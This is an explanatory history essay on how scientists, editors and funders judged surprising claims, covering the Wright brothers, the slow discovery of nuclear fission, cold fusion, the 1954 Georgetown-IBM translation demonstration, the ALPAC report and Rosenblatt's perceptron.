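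*Scientific American* took longer to be convinced. It called the Kitty Hawk flight successful in June 1904 and credited the brothers with a flight of over half a mile in December 1905, but it would not accept the claim that they had flown 24 miles. On January 13, 1906, in an article headed "The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance," it pointed out that Langley's model had never flown more than a mile and that the brothers avoided public trials. It found it incredible that American reporters, who would go to great lengths for a story, had missed this one. It also asked why the inventors would offer the machine to France before their own government.

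The arguments about reporters and France were reasonable inferences from false premises. The *Dayton Daily News* had reported the flights on October 5, and a Cincinnati paper copied the story the next day. The editors could have learned about the story by writing to Dayton, and the brothers had already sent a list of witnesses to a French aeronautical journal, *L'Aérophile*, in December. The brothers had also gone to the Army first, but the editors could not have known this, because Wilbur had told nobody outside the family except Chanute about the refusal. He feared that disclosing it would hurt negotiations elsewhere.

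In March the brothers gave the Aero Club of America a statement with the names of 17 witnesses. *Scientific American* mailed all of them a list of questions and got 11 replies. Its editor also wrote to Chanute for confirmation. On April 7 the magazine published the results to "dispel any lingering doubt." The brothers had chosen the witnesses, which weakens the test a little, but Weaver had found farmers who told the same story. The inquiry took less than four weeks and cost little more than postage.

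The magazine's editors doubted an extraordinary claim for 12 weeks and then checked it. That was a fairly good response, though they could have checked sooner. Retellings tend to leave out the check. Van Hare (2016), in *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance*, goes from the doubting article to the magazine's praise of the brothers in 1909, as though the editors had held out for three years.

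### Aviators in Europe

The same evidence divided Europe's aviators. When Lahm presented Weaver's findings to the Aéro-Club, the members argued late into the night, and nearly all of them except Lahm and an army captain named Ferdinand Ferber remained skeptical. Several Frenchmen were building their own machines, and Kelly thinks many members did not want the story to be true. In London, the president of the Aeronautical Society heard a letter from Orville, which appears in *Recent Experiments of the Brothers Wright*. He called it a remarkable statement and wanted details. Prominent members of the Austrian society believed the brothers, according to Chanute, while the leading German journal called the story an American bluff. A group of Parisians believed the story enough to take an option on the first machine offered for sale, as the brothers told Lahm in a letter of January 3, 1906.

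French doubts about the Wrights grew while the brothers were not flying. In November 1907, after Henri Farman had flown near Paris, Ernest Archdeacon, a leading promoter of French aviation, told the Aéro-Club that he increasingly doubted the Wrights had flown at all. He mocked their "phantom machine," in remarks translated in a footnote to one of Chanute's letters, and said they should have flown in front of official observers and a crowd, as Farman had. That is a fair standard for awarding a record, but it was a poor reason to disbelieve the flights, because the club had had Weaver's report for almost two years.

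### How much the secrecy excuses

Kelly says the brothers were never secretive and that journalists later invented the secrecy to cover their embarrassment. The brothers did invite the press in May 1904, but their own letters contradict him about the period after that. They timed flights for when no streetcar was in sight, and Wilbur told Chanute in October 1905 that they had "unwisely permitted" friends to watch. They stopped flying because of the *Daily News* story, which came from those friends.

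The Wright brothers had no patent until 1906 and feared that anyone who got a good look at their machine could copy it. Wilbur therefore refused to show it to any government without some assurance of a sale, while the British War Office refused to commit itself until its representative had seen a flight. Both positions were reasonable, but together they produced a deadlock. To get around it, the brothers asked France for a million francs, payable only after the machine flew 50 kilometers in an hour or less before official observers, and offered Britain similar terms. Because payment depended on the flight, even a buyer who thought the brothers were probably frauds could have accepted such a contract.

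The secrecy is a good excuse for newspaper readers in New York or Paris, who had only the brothers' word and a history of false reports to go on, but a poor one for the Army, which ignored an offer of proof, and for editors who lived a streetcar ride from the field. It also hurt the brothers. In January 1908 Wilbur wrote that their real difficulty had been convincing army officials that any airplane could be practical, and that the French experimenters' troubles had made this harder. Two and a half more years of visible flying might have convinced the officials.

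### The public flights of 1908

The US Army changed its mind before the public did. Reports of European interest had reached Washington, and in 1907 President Theodore Roosevelt sent the War Department a clipping about the brothers and ordered it to investigate. Early in 1908 the Army agreed to pay $25,000 for a machine if it could carry two people for an hour and reach 40 miles an hour.

That spring the brothers returned to Kitty Hawk to practice. In May, reporters hid in the woods with field glasses for four days and wired home that the flights were real. One of them, Byron Newton of the *New York Herald*, then sent an article to a leading magazine, whose editor returned it because it did not "qualify either as fact or fiction."

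Wilbur made his first public flight near Le Mans in France on August 8. The French could already fly by then, so his control of the machine surprised them more than the fact that it flew. They kept their wings level and skidded through turns for fear of tipping over, whereas he banked steeply and went where he liked. "We are beaten," said Léon Delagrange, one of their best pilots. On September 6 Delagrange set a French record of just under 30 minutes, and on September 21 Wilbur stayed up for an hour and a half. Wilbur told Chanute the French were now so kind to him that they seemed to be making up for their "former abuse."

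Orville began the Army's trials at Fort Myer, Virginia, in early September, in front of fewer than a thousand people. The president's son recalled that the crowd gasped in complete surprise when the machine rose. Orville thought that not even the officers in charge had expected him to fly. The Army could agree to the contract without expecting success, because it had to pay only if the machine passed its tests. The brothers had proposed similar terms in 1905.

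## Nuclear fission in 1934 and 1939, and cold fusion in 1989

People who doubted the Wright brothers had to question witnesses or wait for a flight, because nobody else had a machine like theirs. Physicists can often check a doubtful claim by repeating the experiment in their own laboratories. If an independent group gets the same result, this is called a *replication*. In January 1939, physicists confirmed in less than four weeks that uranium nuclei can split. In 1989, they concluded within a few months that a claim of nuclear fusion at room temperature was probably wrong. But uranium had been splitting in laboratories since 1934, and physicists who repeated those early experiments agreed on a false explanation for more than four years.

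### Fermi's new elements

An atom's nucleus contains protons, which carry a positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. The number of protons, called the atomic number, determines which element the atom is. A nucleus repels other positively charged particles but not neutrons, so in 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding one element after another with neutrons from a small glass tube of beryllium powder and radon. Fermi (1934), in *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92*, reported that 47 of the 68 elements tried so far had become radioactive. Often the nucleus absorbed a neutron, and then one of its neutrons turned into a proton, which changed the atom into the element with the next higher atomic number.

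Uranium, with 92 protons, was the heaviest element known, so the same process should have produced element 93. Every radioactive substance has a half-life, the time it takes to lose half its activity. The bombarded uranium did become radioactive, but the group found at least five half-lives, from 10 seconds to somewhere between 40 minutes and a day, which was too many for one new element.

Fermi's group tried to identify the substance with a 13-minute half-life. There was far too little of it to see or weigh, so they followed its radioactivity through chemical reactions. They dissolved the uranium in nitric acid, added a manganese salt and made the manganese settle out as a solid, which carried much of the 13-minute activity with it. Then they repeated the process with known radioactive elements in the solution. Thorium, for example, stayed in the liquid, so the substance was not thorium.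 After ruling out uranium and most of the elements down to lead (number 82), Fermi suggested that it might be element 93, which he expected to resemble manganese and its heavier relative rhenium, but he called it premature to settle on any account of the decays.

Fermi's colleague Emilio Segrè later explained in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* why the chemistry had misled the group. They expected element 93 to behave like rhenium, but it doesn't resemble rhenium at all. By bad luck, one of the products of splitting uranium is technetium, element 43, which behaves very much like rhenium. Nobody could have recognized technetium in 1934, because Segrè and a colleague only discovered it in 1937.

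### Why splitting seemed impossible

The heaviest thing anyone had seen leave a nucleus was an alpha particle, which has two protons and two neutrons. Pearson (2015) explains in *On the belated discovery of fission* that physicists also had a theoretical reason to think nothing heavier could get out. A piece of a nucleus has to cross an energy barrier to escape. In 1928 George Gamow had shown that a piece without enough energy to get over the barrier can still occasionally pass through it. The chance of this falls exponentially as the product of the two separating pieces' electric charges increases. When an alpha particle leaves uranium, that product is 2 × 90, or 180. For two equal halves it is 46 × 46, or 2,116. According to Pearson, the theory made an even split about 10^−453 times as likely as the release of an alpha particle.

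This calculation assumed that the neutron knocks an existing cluster out of the nucleus while the rest stays in place. In 1936 Niels Bohr, the leading nuclear theorist, proposed instead that a captured neutron shares its energy with the whole nucleus. That removed part of the objection to the idea that a nucleus could split, but Bohr pictured the nucleus as an elastic solid, which would not easily pull apart.

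By 1934 there was also an argument in favor of fission, since physicists knew enough about the energies of nuclei to work out that splitting uranium would release a great deal of energy. Pearson finds it remarkable that Fermi apparently never considered this.

### Ida Noddack's suggestion

In September 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack, a co-discoverer of rhenium, published a criticism of Fermi's work. *Fissão nuclear e transurânicos em nove traduções* (Cordeiro, Ferreira and Soares, 2025) includes a Portuguese translation. Noddack pointed out that Fermi had stopped at lead for no good reason and had skipped polonium, element 84. She also tested his method by dissolving a few milligrams of almost every stable element in nitric acid and repeating the manganese step. The solid carried down nearly all of the titanium, tungsten, platinum and several other elements, and some of the nickel and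 cobalt. In a separate test, it carried down almost all the polonium. The 13-minute substance could therefore have been one of many elements. Noddack added that a heavy nucleus struck by a neutron might conceivably break into several large fragments, which would be isotopes (varieties) of known elements far from uranium.

She was right, and she also judged other people's claims well. In the same article, she discussed Odolen Koblic's claim to have extracted element 93, which he named bohemium, from water used to wash uranium ore. She analyzed his samples and found silver, vanadium and tungsten. When she told him, he withdrew his claim.

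But Noddack never bombarded uranium herself. Segrè found this astounding because he thought the experiment would have been easy for her. Nobody seems to have recorded her reasons. The American Physical Society's *December 1938* notes that she also didn't explain how a nucleus could break up.

Groups in Rome, Paris and Berlin all knew of Ida Noddack's paper, and she had sent the Italians a copy. Fermi's group acted on part of it by ruling out polonium, but nobody pursued the rest. Cordeiro and colleagues review several explanations. One is that she and her husband had claimed in the 1920s to have discovered element 43 and never produced convincing evidence. Another is that many people thought her a Nazi and disagreeable. The explanation they find best supported is that the idea that a nucleus could split made no sense in the physics of the time.

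Two facts support that view. Other scientists nominated the Noddacks for the Nobel Prize in Chemistry four times between 1932 and 1937, so her reputation can't have been ruined. A physicist also rejected similar evidence from a colleague. In 1936 Fritz Strassmann, a chemist in Berlin, thought he had found barium, element 56, in bombarded uranium. Pearson reports that Lise Meitner, a physicist who worked with Strassmann, told him more or less to throw the results in the garbage and leave such things to physicists.

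Fermi's group also came close to seeing the fragments by accident. They put uranium in front of an ionization chamber, a gas-filled detector that gives an electrical pulse when a charged particle passes through, to look for alpha particles. Uranium gives off alpha particles naturally, so they covered it with thin aluminum foil to block those, and the foil blocked the fragments too. Segrè had heard that a group in Zurich did a similar experiment, saw the large pulses and blamed the detector. He wasn't sure that his own group would have understood the pulses either.

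So physicists missed the splitting of uranium, which was happening in their own apparatus, and dismissed the suggestion that would have explained it.

### Successful repeats of a misread experiment

Other laboratories checked Fermi's work. Otto Hahn later recalled that he and Meitner set out to verify it in Berlin. They at first confirmed it, even though they used quite different chemistry. In May 1935 an American magazine ran the headline *Element 93 Discovery Is Now Confirmed by American*.

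The radioactivity was real and reproducible, but all the groups assumed that the products had to be close to uranium in the periodic table. If a product behaved like osmium, element 76, they took it for an unknown heavier relative of osmium. By 1938 the Berlin group had listed 16 kinds of nucleus, with atomic numbers from 88 to 96. To explain their results, they had to suppose that several of these nuclei existed in two or three forms with different half-lives, which was very unusual. In Paris, one of the products Irène Curie and Pavel Savitch found was lanthanum, element 57, but they could not believe this even though it behaved almost exactly like lanthanum.

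Hahn couldn't believe it either. He decided Curie's chemistry must be wrong and set out to repeat some of her experiments. That work led to the discovery of fission.

### Barium

Meitner, who was of Jewish descent, fled Germany in July 1938, and Hahn and Strassmann continued the work without her. They found several radioactive products that settled out of solution with barium. They took these for radium, which is chemically similar to barium and, as element 88, close enough to uranium in atomic number to be a plausible product.

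To make sure, they used a standard method for separating radium from barium. When barium bromide crystallizes slowly from a solution that also contains radium, the radium becomes concentrated in the crystals. Their products did not become concentrated at all. They then repeated the crystallization with one of the products and real radium in the same solution, so a fault in their technique would have affected both. The real radium became concentrated as usual, while their product stayed evenly spread through the barium.

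In *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation*, Hahn and Strassmann (1939) wrote that as chemists they ought to call the substance barium, but could not yet take a step so contrary to all experience in nuclear physics. They added that a series of coincidences might have misled them. They submitted the paper on December 22, 1938, twelve days after Fermi had received a Nobel Prize partly for creating new elements.

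Hahn had already written to Meitner, who was spending Christmas in Sweden with her nephew Otto Frisch, a physicist from Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. Meitner and Frisch (1939), in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, compared a heavy nucleus to a drop of liquid. Something like surface tension holds the nucleus together, while the repulsion between its protons pushes it apart. They estimated that the two effects would cancel at an atomic number of around 100, so uranium would be only barely stable. A captured neutron could make the nucleus wobble until it stretched and divided in two. This division did not require anything to pass through a barrier, as Gamow's theory did, so the tiny probability of that happening no longer mattered.

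They estimated the energy in two ways. The repulsion between the two halves would drive them apart with about 200 million electron volts (MeV). The halves would also weigh less than the original nucleus by about a fifth of a proton's mass, which is equivalent to about 200 MeV by Einstein's E = mc². A typical chemical reaction releases about one electron volt. When Frisch told Bohr on January 3, Bohr agreed within five minutes and was astonished that he hadn't thought of it himself, according to letters quoted in *Bringing the news of fission to America* (Stuewer, 1985).

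### Confirmation in January 1939

A skeptical colleague, George Placzek, prompted Frisch to look for physical evidence. Frisch (1939), in *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment*, lined an ionization chamber with uranium and set the counter to ignore small pulses from alpha particles. With a neutron source nearby, he counted about 15 large pulses a minute. When he took away either the neutrons or the uranium, he counted none in several hours. He also checked that the count rose in proportion to the strength of the source. It would have risen faster if the large pulses had been small ones arriving together.

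| Date in 1939 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 6 | Hahn and Strassmann's paper appears |
| January 13 | Frisch detects the fragments in Copenhagen |
| January 25 | A group at Columbia University detects them |
| January 28 | Groups at Johns Hopkins University and the Carnegie Institution detect them |
| January 31 | Luis Alvarez and a colleague detect them at Berkeley |

Bohr had carried the news to the United States but didn't yet know about Frisch's experiment, so the American groups were not copying it. Alvarez read about fission in a newspaper and saw the pulses the same day he got the details. These groups could work so quickly because they already had the equipment. Pearson thinks the experiment would have been no harder in 1935.

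In a second paper, Hahn and Strassmann (1939) said they had conclusively proved that barium was produced, but they still believed they had also made elements beyond uranium. Meitner and Frisch had already suggested, correctly, that these supposed elements were probably fragments of uranium too.

### Whether fission could be used

Physicists could accept that uranium splits and still doubt that anyone could get power or a bomb from it. Either would require a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split more nuclei.

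The physicist Leo Szilard had thought of chain reactions in 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the nucleus, had called industrial atomic energy "moonshine." He applied for a patent and looked for an element that could sustain one. An error in the published mass of helium led him to suspect beryllium first. He later suspected indium, and was wrong about both. On December 21, 1938, he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann submitted their paper the next day, and Szilard canceled his request in January.

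Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalls that after hearing about fission he wanted physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions, and asked Isidor Rabi, a colleague of Fermi's at Columbia, to tell Fermi this. Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked Fermi what he meant, he said there was a remote possibility, about 10%, that uranium would release neutrons and allow a chain reaction. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard writes that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

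The figure is uncertain because the account comes only from Szilard, who recorded it some twenty years later. Retellings have also changed the account. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an If Anyone Builds It web page about the dangers of AI, ends the exchange with Fermi reconsidering, whereas in Szilard's version the two continued to disagree.

If Fermi did say 10%, his estimate was probably too low given what physicists knew. Heavy nuclei have a higher proportion of neutrons than medium-sized ones, so the fragments of uranium start out with too many, and Szilard saw at once that they should release some. The later success of chain reactions doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since things with a 10% chance do happen. But the two men disagreed mainly about what to do, and Szilard's precautions made sense even at 10%. Fermi did not ignore the possibility. He had thought of it independently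 and was preparing an experiment to test it.

Some others needed no persuading. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Niels Bohr Announces the Discovery of Fission*, when Bohr announced fission at a conference in Washington on January 26, someone whispered to the physicist Edward Teller that perhaps they should not discuss it.

Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and, on March 3, detected the neutrons with Walter Zinn in a single afternoon. Fermi's group soon detected them too, using the same radium. Finding out whether a chain reaction would work took much longer. That spring, Fermi and Szilard measured neutrons from uranium in water and thought that such a system would probably sustain a chain reaction. Placzek then pointed out that they had not properly accounted for the neutrons that water absorbs. The US Navy listened to Fermi and did nothing,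 and later told Szilard that it had almost no way to fund such work. Fermi's reactor in Chicago produced the first sustained chain reaction in December 1942, nearly four years after physicists had accepted fission.

### Cold fusion

On March 23, 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a simple electrical cell. Fusion joins light nuclei and normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees, because the nuclei repel each other. Fleischmann and Pons passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. The deuterium soaked into a palladium electrode. They said that the cell gave off more heat than chemical reactions could explain, and that the deuterium must be fusing.

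Other scientists could test this without measuring heat, because fusing deuterium leaves products behind. Greco (2021), in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, lists the possible reactions. One produces helium-3 and a neutron and releases 3.27 MeV. Another produces tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and a proton, and releases 4.03 MeV. In ordinary fusion these two are about equally common, and a third reaction, which makes helium-4, is very rare. The average release is therefore about 3.65 MeV, or 5.8 × 10^−13 joules, and one watt of heat would require

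1 / (5.8 × 10^−13) ≈ 1.7 × 10^12 reactions per second

Half of these reactions would release a neutron, producing more than 800 billion neutrons a second. Supporters of cold fusion later argued that deuterium inside palladium turns directly into helium-4 and heat, without the neutrons. If so, helium should build up in the cell.

The experiment looked cheap. Pons told Congress that he and Fleischmann had spent $100,000 of their own money on it over five years, according to Physics Today. Many laboratories tried it within weeks, and a few reported success. On April 10 a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology announced that it had detected neutrons. The group withdrew the claim three days later, after finding that its detector gave false readings when warm.

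More careful attempts found nothing. A June summary prepared for the Energy Research Advisory Board (1989), which advised the US Department of Energy, describes work at Sandia, one of the department's laboratories. Researchers there ran Utah-type cells for up to 45 days and measured no extra heat, tritium or neutrons. With another laboratory, they tested samples, including some from Texas A&M University, and found neither helium-3 nor helium-4. They also forced deuterium into palladium by other methods, at up to 1.6 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, and detected no charged particles from fusion. Their neutron detectors gave unexpected false signals, both single counts and bursts. When many laboratories look for a faint signal with instruments like these, some will mistake a false signal for a real one.

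If a real effect is hard to produce, failed attempts are weaker evidence against it than they seem. Suppose cold fusion were real but worked in only a quarter of competent attempts. Ten independent attempts would then all fail about 6% of the time (0.75^10), so ten failures would be strong evidence against the claim, unless all ten groups had made the same mistake, such as using the wrong kind of palladium.

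Before the results were in, the University of Utah's president suggested that Congress provide $25 million to $40 million toward a $100 million cold fusion institute. The energy secretary had meanwhile asked for an expert panel. Its draft report in July called the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*. The final version, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), followed in November. The panel recommended against special funds or research centers but thought that some puzzling results deserved further study, as the Los Angeles Times' *No to Cold Fusion Funding* reported. This was reasonable because the claim was probably false but still inexpensive to investigate.

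### Later tests

Four American and Canadian scientists later reviewed the Utah experiments and found some evidence of extra heat but no proof of fusion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion*. In 2004 the Department of Energy reviewed cold fusion again at the request of scientists working on it, and its reviewers reached much the same conclusions as in 1989.

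The most thorough recent check began in 2015, when Google funded researchers from several institutions to re-examine cold fusion. They published their results in *Nature* in 2019. They found no evidence for the original claims but thought several related questions were worth pursuing, as Space Daily reports.

One member of that team, Curtis Berlinguette, has since led a project whose results appeared in *Nature* in August 2025. UBC's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) describes a benchtop machine, built at the University of British Columbia, that fires deuterium ions into a palladium target already containing deuterium. Some of the nuclei fuse when they collide. When the researchers used an electrical cell to push more deuterium into the palladium, the fusion rate rose by an average of 15%. The machine consumes 15 watts and produces about a billionth of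 a watt, according to Nature Asia (2025). The experiment shows that electrochemistry can modestly increase fusion that a beam of fast particles has already started, but not that an electrical cell can cause fusion by itself, which is what Fleischmann and Pons claimed.

*When It Comes to Fusion, Materials Matter* (Marlin, 2026), a forum post, reproduces an announcement of a July 2026 result from the University of California, Davis, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Researchers there loaded palladium and titanium foils with deuterium and measured fusion rates up to a quintillion (10^18) times higher than in bare reactions, at energies below 2,500 electron volts. The rate in bare reactions is so close to zero that even a quintillion times as much may be a tiny amount of power. Also, 2,500 electron volts is about 100,000 times the typical energy of an atom at room temperature.

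In August, Berkeley Lab (2026) described a related method in which alpha particles from a radioactive source trigger fusion in a metal loaded with deuterium. The lab attributes the effect to electrons in the metal, which partly shield the nuclei from each other's repulsion. The reaction gives off protons and neutrons with the expected energies. If this work holds up, people who thought a metal could hardly affect fusion were wrong. It wouldn't vindicate the claims about the Utah cells, which had no outside source of fast particles and didn't produce the radiation expected from fusion that released the claimed heat.

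### The appeal to the Wright brothers

Supporters of cold fusion have often explained its rejection by comparing it with the airplane. Rothwell (1999), in *The Wright Brothers and Cold Fusion*, asks why people ignore and attack cold fusion if it is real, and answers that "we have been down this road before." He mentions antiseptics and the transcontinental railroad, then tells the Wrights' story at length.

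Every precedent he cites turned out well, so the comparison has the selection problem that affects most lists of rejected ideas. Koblic's bohemium was also rejected, and it was in fact a mixture of silver, vanadium and tungsten. The rejection of cold fusion therefore doesn't show whether it is more like the airplane or bohemium.

Rothwell is more convincing when he criticizes particular replications. He describes a scientist who repeated an experiment with glass beads instead of plastic ones, saw no heat and called the difference minor. Similarly, a French officer had built a supposed copy of a Wright machine with flat wings, although the curve was essential. Small differences can hide a real effect, as the aluminum foil did in Rome. But a believer can blame any failed replication on such a difference unless someone specifies in advance which conditions are sufficient for success.

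He complains in his own history that for years nobody seriously tried to copy the Wrights' airplane, but many well-equipped laboratories tried to copy the Utah cell within weeks, and some kept trying for months. The Wrights also flew farther each year from 1903 to 1905, whereas cold fusion researchers never found a procedure that worked reliably for skeptics.

### What replication could not do in 1934

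Repeating an experiment shows whether its result is real, but it helps decide between two explanations only if they predict different results. In the 1930s, anyone who bombarded uranium with neutrons would find the same half-lives whether the uranium was splitting or turning into heavier elements, so each successful repeat made Fermi's explanation look better without testing it. Frisch's experiment did test it, because splitting would produce enormous pulses in his detector and forming heavier elements would not. The 1989 searches for neutrons and helium tested cold fusion in the same way, since fusion had to produce one or the other if it was the source of the heat.

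Physicists in 1934 had the equipment for Frisch's experiment but saw no reason to do it. Pearson thinks that if they had taken Noddack a little more seriously, somebody would have tried it, if only to prove her wrong. Cold fusion got that kind of attention because its proponents promised cheap energy at a press conference. Noddack had made a brief suggestion in a chemistry journal, and her colleagues thought it too implausible to be worth refuting.

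## Machine translation in 1954 and the perceptron in 1958

In January 1954 a computer in New York translated Russian sentences into readable English, and in July 1958 another computer learned to tell left from right. Both programs really ran, so replication would not have helped people judge the demonstrations. Observers misjudged how soon such machines would cope with ordinary text and pictures.

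### Six rules for 250 words

Georgetown University and IBM developed the translation program. Leon Dostert, who had set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials, directed Georgetown's language institute. He went to a 1952 conference on machine translation as a skeptic and left convinced that a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the linguist Paul Garvin then handled the language side and Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program. On January 7, 1954, an operator who knew no Russian fed in Russian sentences on punched cards, and the computer printed English translations.

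Dostert and Garvin had selected about 60 sentences, mostly short statements about chemistry, and the dictionary contained only the 250 entries those sentences needed. Some entries were for whole words and some for stems or endings. Each had at most two English translations, along with number codes. One code determined which of six rules the computer applied, and the computer checked the others when applying rules to neighboring entries. The rules could copy a translation, choose between two by checking the entries just before or after, leave something out, or swap the order of two items.

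Newspapers particularly liked the sentence "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius," which the program translated from Russian.

| Russian | Possible English | What the program did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | Copied the only translation | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal, angle | Found code 222 on the next entry, which meant "take the second" | angle |
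| -a | of, (nothing) | Found no code 23 just before, so took "of" and moved it in front | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | Copied the only translation | is determined |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation, the relation | Found code 25 on the ending of the next word, so took the second | the relation |
| -yem | by, (nothing) | Found no code 23, so took "by" and moved it in front | by the relation |
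| dlyin-, -i | length; of | Treated the ending in the same way | of length |
| dug-, -yi | arc; of | Treated the ending in the same way | of arc |
| k | to, for | Found code 221 on the next entry, which meant "take the first" | to |
| radyius- | radius | Copied the only translation | radius |
| -u | to, (nothing) | Found code 23 on "k," so printed nothing | |

The choice between "coal" and "angle" reflects a real distinction in Russian, where *uglya* is a form of the word for coal and *ugla* a form of the word for angle. Other choices worked only for the sentences on the list. The verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes," among other things, and the program chose between these two using a code on the preceding word. Garvin gave "Vladimir" the code for "appears" because one sentence had Vladimir appearing late for work. Russians can use the same verb to say that someone is a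 director, so the program would also have used "appears" in a sentence calling Vladimir a director.

The sentences included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. Russian has no equivalents of "the" and "a," and Garvin mostly avoided sentences that would need them in English. Hutchins concludes that the program could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same few patterns if someone had added the words, but that Garvin had written the codes for the general sentences just for the demonstration.

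### Forecasts and funding

Dostert said that machine translation in important areas of several languages might be "an accomplished fact" in five years, or perhaps three. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a special translating computer in about the same time. Dostert also estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which was 80 times as many words as his system had, with only about 17 times as many rules. He had tried only one size of system, so he had no measurements to support the estimate.

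According to IBM's press release, even this small piece of two languages had taken two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile, a hint that the work would grow faster. Most reporters left that out but repeated Dostert's description of the experiment as a "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, which he meant as a caution about how much remained to be done. The comparison was still too generous, because the Wrights went from 59 seconds to 38 minutes in the air by improving one basic design, while Georgetown's researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

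By then the demonstration had attracted money, which was probably what Dostert most wanted. The Central Intelligence Agency, whose director was a friend of his, provided about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million more, through the National Science Foundation. Other researchers in the field disliked the publicity and thought it premature. But the demonstration also prompted new groups to start work, some with better methods. Dimitrij Panov, who directed a Soviet information institute, apparently saw the program at IBM in early 1954. By 1956 his group in Moscow had a prototype that recorded each word's part of speech and kept grammar separate from the dictionary, so researchers could extend it to new subjects.

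### The ALPAC report

Ten years after the demonstration, the agencies funding the research had the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee to assess the results. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) was led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), estimated that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work, compared with roughly $13 million a year on all its translation. The committee found that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine without human help, and it saw no immediate prospect of anyone doing so.

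In 1962, the Georgetown project had tried to produce useful translations, but people had to correct them. The corrected translations took slightly longer than ordinary human ones and cost more. In one test, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee printed four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. The system based on Georgetown's work turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets," and the Air Force's system turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics." Choosing the right meaning here was the same kind of problem as choosing between "coal" and "angle," but now it arose in text that nobody had selected.

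The committee set 11 sentences from the 1954 program beside these passages and remarked that the 1954 sentences were more readable. It called such early results "deceptively encouraging." Hutchins objects that ALPAC used the 1954 output as a standard without recognizing that Georgetown had designed the program for a small range of sentences. His objection seems unfair, because the committee described the text as "simple, or selected" and added in a footnote that good output on such text had no practical significance. In a statement printed with the report, Pierce concluded more generally that small-scale experiments and miniature models of language had been seriously deceptive, and that researchers could deal with the real problems "only above a certain scale."

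Pierce wanted the government to spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on studying language with computers, so the committee was not recommending that it abandon the subject. The committee thought a sudden success very unlikely but did not rule one out, and it saw little need for one because the United States had more translators than work for them. According to the translation company Pangeanic, however, the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and left the public with the message that machine translation was hopeless. The report probably gets too much blame for the lost funding, since Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the agencies had already been cutting their support for four or five years.

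### How a perceptron learns

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted a machine that would learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. His perceptron was an early *neural network*, a system of simple units loosely modeled on nerve cells. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the Mark I, the version that Rosenblatt's team built. Its "retina" of 400 light sensors fed 512 "association units" through fixed and mostly random connections. These units fed eight response units through connections whose strengths, or weights, could change.

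A response unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. If the total reaches a threshold, the unit fires (output 1), and otherwise it stays silent (output 0). When the output is wrong, the trainer changes each weight according to the rule

change in weight = η × (correct output − actual output) × signal

where η sets the size of the correction. The weights of active connections therefore go up if the unit should have fired and didn't, and down if it fired and shouldn't have. Rosenblatt published the rule in this form in 1960.

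Suppose a unit is connected directly to six sensors in a row and should fire when a mark two sensors wide is on the left. The threshold and η are both 1, and the weights start at arbitrary values.

| Mark covers sensors | Correct output | Total | Actual output | Weights afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (left) | 1 | 0 | 0, wrong | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 5 and 6 (right) | 0 | 1 | 1, wrong | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1 |
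| 2 and 3 (left) | 1 | 1 | 1, right | no change |
| 4 and 5 (right) | 0 | 0 | 0, right | no change |

After two corrections, the unit classifies all four marks correctly, including two that were not used in training. It gets the new ones right because each shares a sensor with a training mark. If the third mark had covered only sensor 3, the total would have been 0 and the answer would have been wrong.

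Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights solves a problem, this procedure will find a solution after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky, who became the perceptron's leading critic, didn't believe this at first and later said he had tremendous admiration for Rosenblatt for guessing it. But the theorem doesn't establish which problems a set of weights can solve.

### Left and right in July 1958

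The Office of Naval Research, which funded the project, presented it to the press in Washington in July 1958. The Mark I did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704. The computer received 100 squares, each placed at random on the left or right side of a field, and identified the side correctly 97 times. Rosenblatt said it had learned the difference after 30 or 40 squares.

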